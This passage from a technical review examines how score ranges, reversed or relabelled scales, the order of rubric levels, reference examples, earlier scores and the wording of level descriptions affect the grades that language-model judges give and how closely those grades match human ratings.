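The raw scores also cast doubt on some of the counts. On the 6.2–7.2 range, a fall from full marks to 7.0 is exactly 20 points, so it shouldn't count as more than 20. Yet Kim and colleagues report that 57.7% of scores on that range moved by more than 20 points, nearly the same as the share of 7s. The likely cause is rounding error in standard floating-point arithmetic, where 7.0 minus 6.2 comes out slightly below 0.8, making the move slightly larger than 20 points. The same error can push a fall from 4.7 to 4.6 just over the 10-point threshold, so the 59.2%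 for 3.7–4.7 may be inflated too. The 81.5% is more reliable because a fall of 20 points is well over 10.

Developers are unlikely to choose 6.2–7.2 for a rubric, so the extreme figure is weak evidence about ordinary scales. A milder form of the problem can occur on any scale where the judge avoids the stated maximum. If its usual score for an excellent response is 95 out of 100 on one scale and 5 out of 5 on another, converting both to percentages creates a 5-point difference, because the conversion formula assumes that the judge uses the whole range. Fitting the judge's scores to a set of human scores would correct this.

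### Listing the allowed scores or stating the maximum

Kim and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. One listed every allowed score, for example 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The other told the judge to give the maximum to a perfect answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one, and values in between to partially correct ones. The table gives the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from the scores on the 0–5 scale, averaged over the six benchmarks.

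| Range | Original prompt | Allowed scores listed | Maximum stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 82.6% | 62.7% | 32.4% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 69.0% | 45.3% | 29.0% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 23.2% | 18.9% | 15.0% |

Stating the maximum helped more on all three ranges. But the prompt that did so also explained the minimum and the middle, so the improvement may come from describing the whole scale.

Both changes worked best on mathematics. For MATH-500 on the 6.2–7.2 range, the list reduced movement from 64.8% to 25.4%, and stating the maximum reduced it to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the list reduced movement from 97.1% to 93.7%, and stating the maximum reduced it to 71.6%. Even when the list included 7.2, the judge gave that score to only 3.0% of Arena-Hard responses, so not knowing which scores were allowed can't be the main problem. Stating the maximum raised that share to 24.2%.

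GPT-5-mini may have judged many of those responses excellent but not perfect. It could give them a 5 on the 0–5 scale and a 7.0 or 7.1, just below the maximum, on the 6.2–7.2 scale. If so, part of the remaining movement reflects real quality differences that the 0–5 scale hid.

### Other judges and other languages

The test with seventeen judges compared the ranges 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 on 568 responses to science and mathematics questions. Because these questions have known answers, Kim and colleagues could also measure whether each judge scored correct responses above incorrect ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

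| Judge | AUROC | Moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 12.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.916 | 51.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.913 | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.907 | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.888 | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.841 | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.696 | 99.1% |

Stronger judges were generally steadier, but there were large exceptions. GPT-OSS-20B separated right from wrong about as well as GPT-5-mini, but more than twice as many of its scores moved. Among the Qwen3 models, movement rose slightly with size, from 15.7% for the 8B model to 21.0% for the 32B model. So a developer can't assume that an accurate judge will give comparable scores on a new range.

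The language of the judging prompt also made a difference. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade English responses to four benchmarks, using judging prompts in different languages. Average movement across the twelve ranges was 14.0% with English prompts, 16.4% with Japanese, 18.0% with Chinese and 19.4% with Korean. It was only 13.5% for Korean responses graded with an English prompt, so the language of the responses seems to matter less. Movement increased most in the odd ranges. On Arena-Hard with 0.74–1.48, it rose from 28.8% with an English prompt to 53.8% with a Korean one and 63.8% with a Chinese one.

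### Which range is closer to the truth

A difference from the 0–5 scores doesn't show that another range is worse, since the 0–5 scores could be wrong. AUROC could show which range is better for questions with known answers, but Kim and colleagues report it by judge, not by range. AUROC also wouldn't detect a uniform drop in scores, since it depends only on their order.

Their only test of whether the range changes the ranking of models used average scores. GPT-5-mini graded eight models on two benchmarks using six ranges, and the ranking never changed, but the gaps between models did. On Arena-Hard, moving from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 lowered the top model's score by 7.2 points and the bottom model's by 12.3. A preference label requires comparing two responses to the same prompt, which is much less stable than an average over hundreds of responses.

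*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared models' ratings on different numeric ranges with human ratings. Ten recent models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity. Each sentence also had ratings from 10 or 15 people on a 1–7 scale. The table gives the models' average error in points on that scale.

| Judge's range | Error on sentiment | Error on toxicity |
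|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1, two decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The finer ranges came closer to the human ratings, but they could also express averages more precisely. Ten human ratings can average 4.6, a score unavailable to a judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7. The comparison between 1–7 and −3 to 3 is fairer, because both have seven levels. They did equally well on sentiment, which runs from negative to positive, but −3 to 3 did worse on toxicity because it made judges too severe. The judges probably read 0, the midpoint, as "not toxic", much as a minus sign changed the meaning of the low end for people rating their success in life. More detailed prompts reduced the problem.

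In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) found the same distortion in a test of five models. When scores could take any value in the range, the judges placed 47–52% of online comments in the top third for toxicity on scales centred on zero, compared with 12–22% on scales without negative numbers. Adding a rubric that listed aspects of toxicity, such as insults and threats, didn't make scores more stable across scales. Raising the reasoning effort of three of the models helped only slightly.

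In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked seven models to answer questions and rate their confidence in their answers, on ranges from 0–5 to 0–100. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best on 0–20 for every model, and worst on 0–5. For GPT-5.2, the efficiency of this separation, where 1 is ideal, was 0.95 on 0–20, 0.92 on 0–100 and 0.84 on 0–5.

This result may not carry over to grading someone else's response, and it depends on how Dai and Wang defined high confidence. They used cutoffs of 90% and 95% of the range. On 0–5, only a 5 is above either cutoff, so a 4 and a 1 count the same, even if a model gives 4 when it is fairly sure and 1 when it is guessing. On 0–100, two of the models most often answered 90, which falls just short of high confidence. A measure that uses the full order of the scores, such as AUROC, would avoid this problem.

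## The same level descriptions with different numbers, letters and order

The prompt used for the thirteen ranges didn't define any score, so the judge had to decide what a 7.0 meant. A rubric that describes its levels should leave less to the judge's interpretation. If the best level is "the response marks every guess as a guess", a judge that follows the description should pick that level for the same responses whether it is labelled 5, 1, A or v, and whether it is listed first or last.

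### Turning the scale upside down

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* checks this by reversing the numbers, so that "5 = excellent" becomes "1 = excellent" while the criteria stay the same. Seven judges scored each response three times, twice with the usual rubric and once with the reversed one. To compare them, the study maps each reversed score $s_r$ back onto the usual scale:

$$\tilde{s}_r = (s_{\min} + s_{\max}) - s_r$$

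When a 1 to 5 scale is reversed, subtracting a score from 6 converts it back to the usual scale. A judge that follows the descriptions gives a good response 4 on the usual scale and 2 on the reversed one, which converts back to 4, so the two scores agree. A judge that tends to write 4 whatever the rubric says gives 4 both times, and the second 4 converts back to 2.

A judge can also give a different score when nothing in the prompt has changed. The study therefore compares two agreement rates:

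- $A_{\text{flip}}$, the share of responses whose usual score equals the mapped-back reversed score
- $A_{\text{floor}}$, the share of responses that get the same score in two runs with the usual rubric

The gap between them, $\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$, is the disagreement that reversal adds to the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

On SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when asked the same question again, but its scores on the usual and reversed scales matched only 80.8% of the time. Reversing the scale therefore changed about 17 more scores in every hundred than repeating the question did. GPT-5.4's scores on the two scales matched at a similar rate, 81.9%, but it repeated its own scores only 86.2% of the time, so the difference was about 4 scores in every hundred.

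The table gives the gap for all seven judges. BiGGen-Bench has a separate rubric for each task, and MT-Bench consists of chatbot conversations. JudgeBench and RewardBench contain pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, although the judges scored each response alone.

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
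| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |

The gap exceeds 0.02, the study's allowance for ordinary noise, in 30 of the 35 combinations, and in 25 of those the confidence interval also lies wholly above zero. The columns aren't comparable, because MT-Bench uses ten levels and the others five, and exact matches are rarer with more levels. Some of the low figures are also uncertain. For example, the confidence interval for GPT-5-mini's 0.008 on BiGGen-Bench reaches 0.100.

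Neither using a larger model nor describing every level removed the gap. The larger Qwen model had the larger gap on four of the five benchmarks. BiGGen-Bench describes all five levels and SummEval's prompt labels only the two ends, yet their average gaps are similar, at 0.082 and 0.094. The tasks also differ, so this comparison is rough.

The criterion made more of a difference. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest gap on consistency, which is whether the summary's claims match the article. Their largest gaps were on coherence or relevance, which need an overall impression. The study suggests that judges rely less on the numbers when they can check the response against something, though it notes that safety, which has fairly explicit criteria, was among the worst affected capabilities on BiGGen-Bench. If that is right, scores for "the response gives a figure that its source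 doesn't contain" should change less when the levels are renumbered than scores for "the response conveys the right amount of confidence".

### What averaging the two directions gains

One remedy is to score each response in both directions and average the results. Compared with a single run, this raised the rank correlation with human scores in 13 of 14 combinations on SummEval and BiGGen-Bench. The gains were small. For Gemma on SummEval, for example, the correlation rose from 0.394 to 0.408. On the three benchmarks with a known better response, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations and fell in two.

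Averaging any two scores reduces noise and allows half points, which break ties. The study's appendix therefore compares the average of one usual and one reversed run with the averages of two usual runs and of two reversed runs, for the four judges whose weights are public. The mixed pair was not clearly better than both of the others in any of the 20 combinations, so most of its benefit may come from scoring twice.

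On RewardBench, Gemma was 2.84 percentage points more accurate with one usual and one reversed run than with two usual runs, but only 0.19 points more accurate than with two reversed runs. The reversed scale alone was therefore about 2.65 points better than the usual one. On SummEval, Gemma did slightly better with the usual scale. A developer with some human scores could try both directions and keep the better one, which takes less computation than scoring everything twice from then on.

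### Minus signs and favourite numbers

A milder change is to keep the order of the labels and change only their numbers. Jo and colleagues used the same verbal labels with and without negative numbers, for example "far left" to "far right" numbered 1 to 5 or −2 to +2. They divided each scale into low, middle and high thirds. Switching between the two kinds of numbering moved 16.3% of texts into a different third on whole-number scales, and 24.4% when the judge could use decimals.

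The effect depended heavily on what the judge was rating. Across both kinds of scale, about 40% of texts changed category for toxicity, but no more than 15% did for political leaning and 10% for sentiment. Only toxicity runs from none to a lot, as compliance with a principle does, so a −2 to +2 scale is a risky choice for rating compliance.

Reversal and renumbering could both change scores because models favour certain numbers. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* turns its random-number test into a correction. The test gives the probability $P_{\text{random}}(y)$ that the model picks each number $y$. When the model later grades a response, the method adjusts its raw preference $l(y)$ for each score:

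$$l(y) + \lambda \log \frac{U(y)}{P_{\text{random}}(y)}$$

Here $U(y)$ is the probability if every number were equally likely, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If a model picks 4 half the time on a scale of 1 to 5, then $U/P_{\text{random}}$ is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. With $\lambda = 1$, the correction multiplies the weight on 4 by 0.4 and then rescales the probabilities.

The test used five small models as judges. When the random-number prompt also described the grading task, their average rank correlation with human scores for the coherence of summaries rose from 0.344 to 0.380. For the helpfulness of chatbot responses, which is closer to grading against a principle, it rose only from 0.130 to 0.138, and an older correction method reached 0.156. A bias towards certain numbers therefore probably accounts for some of the error, but the judges were still poor at rating helpfulness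 after it was corrected.

### Letters, Roman numerals and the order of the list

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the same five level descriptions but changed their order or labels in the prompt. The usual prompt listed levels 1 to 5 in ascending order. One variant listed them in descending order and another in random order, but each number kept its description. Two other variants replaced the numbers, one with letters from E (worst) to A (best) and one with Roman numerals from i to v. The judge always wrote feedback before its score.

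The table shows the flip rate, meaning the share of scores that differed from those with the usual prompt, on BiGGen-Bench.

| Judge | Descending order | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
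| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

Labelling the levels with different numbers or letters usually changed fewer scores than reordering them. Most changes were small. With the levels in descending order, GPT-4o's scores changed by an average of 0.29 points across all responses, or about 1.2 points per changed score.

The overall score distributions changed less than one might expect from the flip rates. With the usual prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of all responses a 5, and Mistral and GPT-4o favoured 4. These patterns mostly held when the order and symbols changed, except in Qwen3-8B, the smallest judge. Many of the upward and downward moves must therefore have cancelled out. A developer who looked only at a chart of the scores could miss that a fifth of the individual grades had changed.

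Some of the changes brought the judge closer to people. These are the rank correlations with human scores on BiGGen-Bench.

| Judge | Usual prompt | Descending order | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.567 | 0.584 | 0.595 | 0.563 | 0.575 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.518 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.511 |
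| Qwen3-8B | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.483 | 0.484 | 0.481 |

Descending order helped all five judges here. Across this benchmark and FLASK, the other one with human scores, it helped in eight of ten cases, letters in five, and Roman numerals and random order in three each. Li and colleagues recommend descending order and unconventional symbols such as letters. Their data give some support to descending order, but letters did no better than chance. They also warn against random order, although GPT-4o had its highest correlation on BiGGen-Bench with it.

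A high flip rate can occur without worse judgments. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4.1's scores used in place of human ones, Roman numerals changed 51.9% of Qwen3-32B's scores, yet its rank correlation with GPT-4.1 rose from 0.696 to 0.716. A shift in leniency could produce this, since rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores.

### How many scores would have changed anyway

Li and colleagues ran each prompt at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token. In principle, a judge then gives the same output for the same prompt every time, so they compared each variant with a single run of the usual prompt and attributed every difference to the change in the prompt.

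The reversal study also used temperature 0, but its judges' scores still varied between identical runs. On BiGGen-Bench, two identical runs gave different scores for 3.0% of responses with Gemma-4-31B and for 19.2% with GPT-5-mini. GPT-4o's flip rate of 16.5% for Roman numerals falls within that range. If GPT-4o is as consistent as Gemma, the numerals caused most of the changes, but if it is as inconsistent as GPT-5-mini, they may have caused none. GPT-4o-mini changed 5.8% of its scores between identical runs, which makes the first possibility more likely for GPT-4o. Only a second run of GPT-4o with the usual prompt would show which is correct.

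The same doubt applies to the differences between judges. Qwen3-8B's 46.2% might mean that small models have trouble with a reordered list, or that this model is inconsistent whatever the list. Running the usual prompt a second time would have helped distinguish the two, and would have taken only one more pass per judge. Jo and colleagues don't report repeat runs either, so some of their category changes must also be noise.

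Repeatability is worse when judges sample their answers at random. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran each of three judges three times with identical prompts and settings. It measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When the task was to choose between two chatbots' replies or call a tie, alpha was 0.27 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.51 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

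Turning off random sampling didn't make the judges more accurate. On a yes-or-no test of whether summaries were factually consistent with their articles, Qwen3-32B averaged 79.4% in a single run with sampling on and 79.2% with it off. Taking the majority verdict of three runs gave 80.6%.

How often a model repeats its own scores can depend on the prompt. In a further check of the reversal study, GPT-4o-mini repeated 90.2% of its scores with the usual rubric but only 86.6% with the reversed one. Its scores under the two rubrics agreed 65.0% of the time, so most of the drop in agreement remains whichever repeat rate is used as the baseline. Ideally, anyone testing a new rubric format would run both the old and new versions twice.

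### A preference for places in the list

The flip rates for descending and random order show that order affects the judge, but not how. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that a judge given a list of described levels is answering a multiple-choice question. It might favour the first or last option, much as pairwise judges favour the response in a particular position.

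To test whether a level's position in the rubric affects how often a judge picks it, researchers scored each response with ten orderings of a five-level rubric. Five orderings start from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and move the first level to the end each time, giving 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 and so on. The other five do the same from 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Every level appears exactly twice in every position. A judge that gives too many 4s regardless of position still picks each position 20% of the time across the ten orderings, so any departure from 20% is an effect of position.

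Six judges differed in which option positions they favoured. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first option more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. A fixed order that favours high scores with one judge can therefore favour low scores with another. Switching from ascending to descending order changes which end of the scale benefits but doesn't remove the position preference.

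For five of the six judges, the preference was weakest with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine, which is a modest reason to use three or five. Changing the temperature or allowing more reasoning did not reliably remove the preference, and telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Describing the levels in prose instead of a list made the preference about a fifth stronger.

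Xu and colleagues then compared three ways of judging each response ten times: with ten balanced orderings, with ten random orderings, and with the usual order every time. In 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, averaging over the balanced orderings gave a clearly higher correlation with human scores than repeating the usual order, by 0.018 to 0.083. It was never clearly worse. Random orderings did about as well as balanced ones. Li and colleagues' warning applies to using a single random order, so it doesn't conflict with averaging over several.

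A developer doesn't need ten orderings. Three gave 70% of the gain and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%, because these judges were nearly deterministic and mostly returned the same score each time.

Averaging over orders helps more than repetition, although averaging over directions did not. This may be because reordering leaves 5 as the best score, so each run is still an ordinary judgment. A reversed scale conflicts with what the model has learned about numbers, so the reversed run may give worse scores for some judges.

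Order also affects which response ranks first. When Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to the same prompt, switching from the usual order to a balanced average over ten orderings changed the top response for 15% to 41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for a position, changed its top choice for 21% to 38% of prompts. Some of these changes could be broken ties, since the average can separate two responses that both scored 4 in the usual order. That would make the balanced average a better source of preference labels, but the 41% would then overstate how often order reversed a real preference.

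When a rubric grades several qualities at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues varied this order while keeping each criterion's scale fixed. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's position significantly affected its score. In the worst case, moving a criterion changed Qwen3.5-9B's average score for it by 0.80 points out of 5. If a prompt asks about honesty, harm and tone together, a low average for honesty could partly reflect its place in the list.

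### Examples with scores attached

Adding two worked examples to the prompt, one for each end of the scale, weakened position preferences by about a third, more than any other prompt change Xu and colleagues tried. An example shows the judge what a level looks like, so the judge can rely less on the level's number or place in a list. An example can also pull other scores towards its own.

Li and colleagues began their research after grading a financial advice assistant and finding that adding one example of a 4-point response shifted the scores of unrelated responses. For a controlled test, they gave the judge a reference answer to the same question, labelled with its score. The benchmarks already had answers worth 5. For the lower scores, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns writing answers to fit the level descriptions and checking that they did.

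When given a reference answer scored 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give the response a similar score. A reference answer scored 5 did not have this effect, and it gave the highest or nearly the highest correlation with human scores. For most judges, it also changed more scores than any reordering or new symbol did, including 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen-Bench. These changes came with better judgments, probably because the reference answer showed what a correct answer contains.

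The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the number. A reference scored 2 is also a worse answer, and it may mislead the judge about the facts. Testing the number alone would require changing the score while keeping the answer the same. On this evidence, the safest example for a principle about guessing is a model answer at the top level. If an author also wants to show a failure, Xu and colleagues' result favours showing examples from the top and bottom levels together.

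*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a version that needs no human scores. The judge first scores an example from the same category of task, and the software then inserts the example and its score into the prompts for other responses. The variants use a good example, a bad one, both, or one from a different category as a control. Because the judge supplies the example scores, a lenient judge would produce lenient examples for scoring the other responses.

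### When the judge sees an earlier score

Some systems have a model revise a response until a judge accepts it, and the earlier score may still be in the prompt when the judge scores the revision. Psychologists call it "anchoring" when an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, which is different from the anchors in a rubric. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether earlier scores pull judges' new scores towards them.

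Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. That score was a random number below 3.99, so it contained no information about the text, but the prompt didn't disclose this.

Seven of the eight judges gave the same texts lower scores when they saw this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's barely changed. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

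The size of the earlier score sometimes made no difference. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's probability of starting its score with a 5 fell from 0.93 to almost zero whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The judge may have been responding to the fact that the text had failed before, rather than to the number. On a summary, however, an earlier score of 3.9 instead of 1.0 raised GPT-4.1's new score by roughly 0.8. Kapetanovic and colleagues never showed a passing score or an irrelevant number, so they can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the earlier failure.

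A person told that an essay had already failed might also mark it more cautiously, which could be sensible if the earlier score were real. But a second judgment influenced by the first can't be an independent check on it. In a company's system for classifying marketing messages, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of another model's mistakes when given only the message, but 11.3% when also given the wrong label.

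Warning the model to ignore the earlier result helped with classification but not with scoring the summary. On a set of messages that the first model had classified correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With a warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was shown. On the summary, the score dropped by 0.46 points with the same warning and 0.43 without it, and asking the judge to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt avoids the problem and takes no extra work.

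## Which levels are described, and how clearly

Survey research mostly favours labelling every level of a scale. For language model judges, describing only the two ends may work just as well.

### Describing the ends or every level

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B score BiGGen-Bench responses from 1 to 5. The full prompt included the "criteria" (the name of the quality to grade and descriptions of all five levels) and a reference answer worth 5. Each judge scored every response five times, and the table shows how well its average scores correlated with human scores.

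| Prompt contains | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

The criteria and the reference answer partly substitute for each other. Removing the criteria lowers GPT-4o's correlation by 0.075 when the prompt includes a reference answer and by 0.151 when it doesn't. Reasoning also makes up for some of the missing text. Having GPT-4o write feedback before its score barely changed the correlation with the full prompt (0.666, against 0.664 without feedback), but raised it when the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference answer (0.487, against 0.422).

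These figures don't show the effect of the level descriptions alone, because removing the criteria also removed the name of the quality being scored. In a second test, Yamauchi and colleagues kept the name and removed only some of the descriptions. Describing only levels 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation with human scores, but it was barely higher than the correlation from describing all five.

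In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) compared prompts of increasing detail on eight datasets. The least detailed prompt had the model score general quality from "1 (bad)" to "5 (very good)". The next added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality". The most detailed defined the criterion and described each level.

| Judge | General quality | Criterion named | Every level described |
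|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

The middle column is in effect a scale with labels only at its ends. Naming the criterion raised the correlation with human scores by about 0.04 on average across the six judges, and describing it in full added about 0.02. Murugadoss and colleagues report that the overall gain from detailed rubrics was at most 4%.

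Some tasks gained more than that. Full descriptions raised the correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 on one set of stories, and from 0.349 to 0.392 on step-by-step reasoning. For harmlessness, the criterion closest to a principle for AI behaviour, the correlation rose from 0.749 to 0.928. But the human harmlessness scores correlated perfectly with a simple measure of how predictable the text was, which suggests there were very few scores. For insightfulness, full descriptions lowered the correlation from 0.444 to 0.339.

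### Why the middle descriptions add so little

One possible reason is that many middle descriptions contain little information. In the logicality rubric, a level 1 story is "full of absurd things", a level 3 story "roughly makes sense", and a level 5 story "totally complies with commonsense". A judge could infer the level 3 description from the other two. Neither study compared vague middle descriptions with specific ones, so this explanation is untested.

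Capable judges may also have already learned the usual standards, in which case full descriptions would add little. The evidence is mixed. GPT-4 Turbo gained almost nothing from full descriptions and the two smallest judges gained most, but GPT-3.5 also gained almost nothing and Phi-3 got worse.

The reference answer in the standard prompt may have contributed to the ends-only result, because it would have given the judge an example of a 5. Yamauchi and colleagues don't report an ends-only test without a reference answer.

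Describing the middle levels could also stop a lenient judge from passing responses that people would fail, while barely changing the correlation. Neither study reports absolute agreement, so the case for describing only the ends of the scale is weaker than the correlations suggest for a developer who uses pass marks or compares average scores.

Full labels mainly make human raters more consistent, and model judges have less room to improve in consistency. When GPT-4o wrote feedback before scoring, Krippendorff's alpha across its five scores was 0.908 with the criteria and 0.909 without them. When it gave only a score, removing the criteria lowered alpha from 0.912 to 0.818.

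Examples can help more than descriptions, though not for every judge. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added more context and three example essays, one high-scoring, one middling and one low-scoring, to rubrics for particular aspects of writing. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores for word choice rose from 0.452 to 0.554, while Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 0.547 to 0.507. The explanations attached to examples may also matter. For one essay task, replacing a longer set of explained examples with three examples lowered GPT-4o's correlation from 0.437 to 0.387.

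### Scores between the descriptions

If raters can use a level, it needs a meaning even when it has no description. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the scores that three undergraduates in Korean language and literature gave to 30 essays on 16 criteria. Most of the essays came from language models, but all the raters were people. Some criteria had descriptions only at the ends of the scale. For example, evidence earned a 5 if it was sufficient and a 1 if it was present but insufficient.

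Of the 1,440 scores, 47 fell between the printed anchors, at levels the rubric didn't define. For example, one rater's scores for creative wording averaged 0.17 across six essays, which implies one score of 1 and five of 0, on a scale with anchors only at 0, 5 and 10. Moving all 47 scores to the nearest anchor below or above changed the average total for each source of essays by at most 1.56 points out of 100, so the gaps made little difference here.

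Raters agreed poorly on two criteria that described only the lowest and highest scores. The single-rater ICC was 0.091 for natural Korean phrasing and 0.185 for creative content. One rater found every model's phrasing more natural than the students', and another found the reverse. Agreement was also poor on creative wording (0.158), which did describe a middle score. These qualities are subjective, so the missing descriptions may not have caused the disagreement.

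For scales that describe only levels 1, 3 and 5, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers either define levels 2 and 4 before scoring starts or use three categories, rather than leave the judge to make up its own rules for the gaps.

Five distinct descriptions can be hard to write, however. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes every level to make clear what each score means, even though some research suggests that undescribed scales might match human scores better. It reports switching to yes-or-no scoring for some criteria because even experts would struggle to apply five levels accurately. If a rubric's author can't explain the difference between a 3 and a 4, using fewer levels is probably better than inventing a distinction.

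### The middle level

There seems to be no published experiment that removes, renames or redefines only the middle level of a judge's rubric and compares the resulting scores with human ones. The ends-only test by Yamauchi and colleagues removed the descriptions of levels 2, 3 and 4 together.

The nearest evidence comes from Jo and colleagues, whose prompts defined the middle of every scale. For political leaning, the middle meant "neutral", and the judges also had to use it when the evidence was "absent, balanced, mixed, ambiguous, or unclear". The judges placed 44% to 67% of news sentences in the middle third, depending on the scale, while the human labels placed 19% there. The human labels recorded the news outlet's leaning, and partisan outlets also print neutral sentences, so the comparison probably overstates the judges' preference for the middle. Even without such a preference, judges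 would often choose a midpoint that covers so many cases.

Judges don't favour the middle of the scale on every task. For film reviews, where the middle also meant "neutral", they placed only 8% to 27% of texts there, slightly fewer than people did.

For toxicity, the judges apparently read a midpoint of 0 as "not toxic" even though its label was "moderately toxic". A label may therefore fail to fix the meaning of the midpoint if the number suggests something else.

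In other experiments, models can give neutral answers when stating their own preferences. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Some models favoured "Depends" and others "Equal Preference", so the name of the neutral option can matter. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that earlier results about a model's preferences didn't replicate once the model could say it was indifferent.

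These results may not carry over to judges, because a model that gives neutral answers to moral questions may still mark a response as breaking a rule. A direct test would give a judge the same responses with several versions of level 3, such as "acceptable", "partly meets the principle" and "marks some guesses but not others", and compare each set of scores with human scores.

### Clearer wording and agreement with people

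If several judges interpret a clause differently, rewriting it should make them agree more. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether it also brings them closer to people. They used five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a procedure that needs no human scores:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric into separate clauses. (HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, already had separate criteria.)
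2. The judges decide whether each response in a development sample passes each clause.
3. The software selects the clauses that cause the most disagreement, up to half the clauses for each quality and never more than five.
4. The editor rewrites those clauses after seeing the disputed responses and the judges' reasons. It adds examples of clear passes and failures if the sample contains any.

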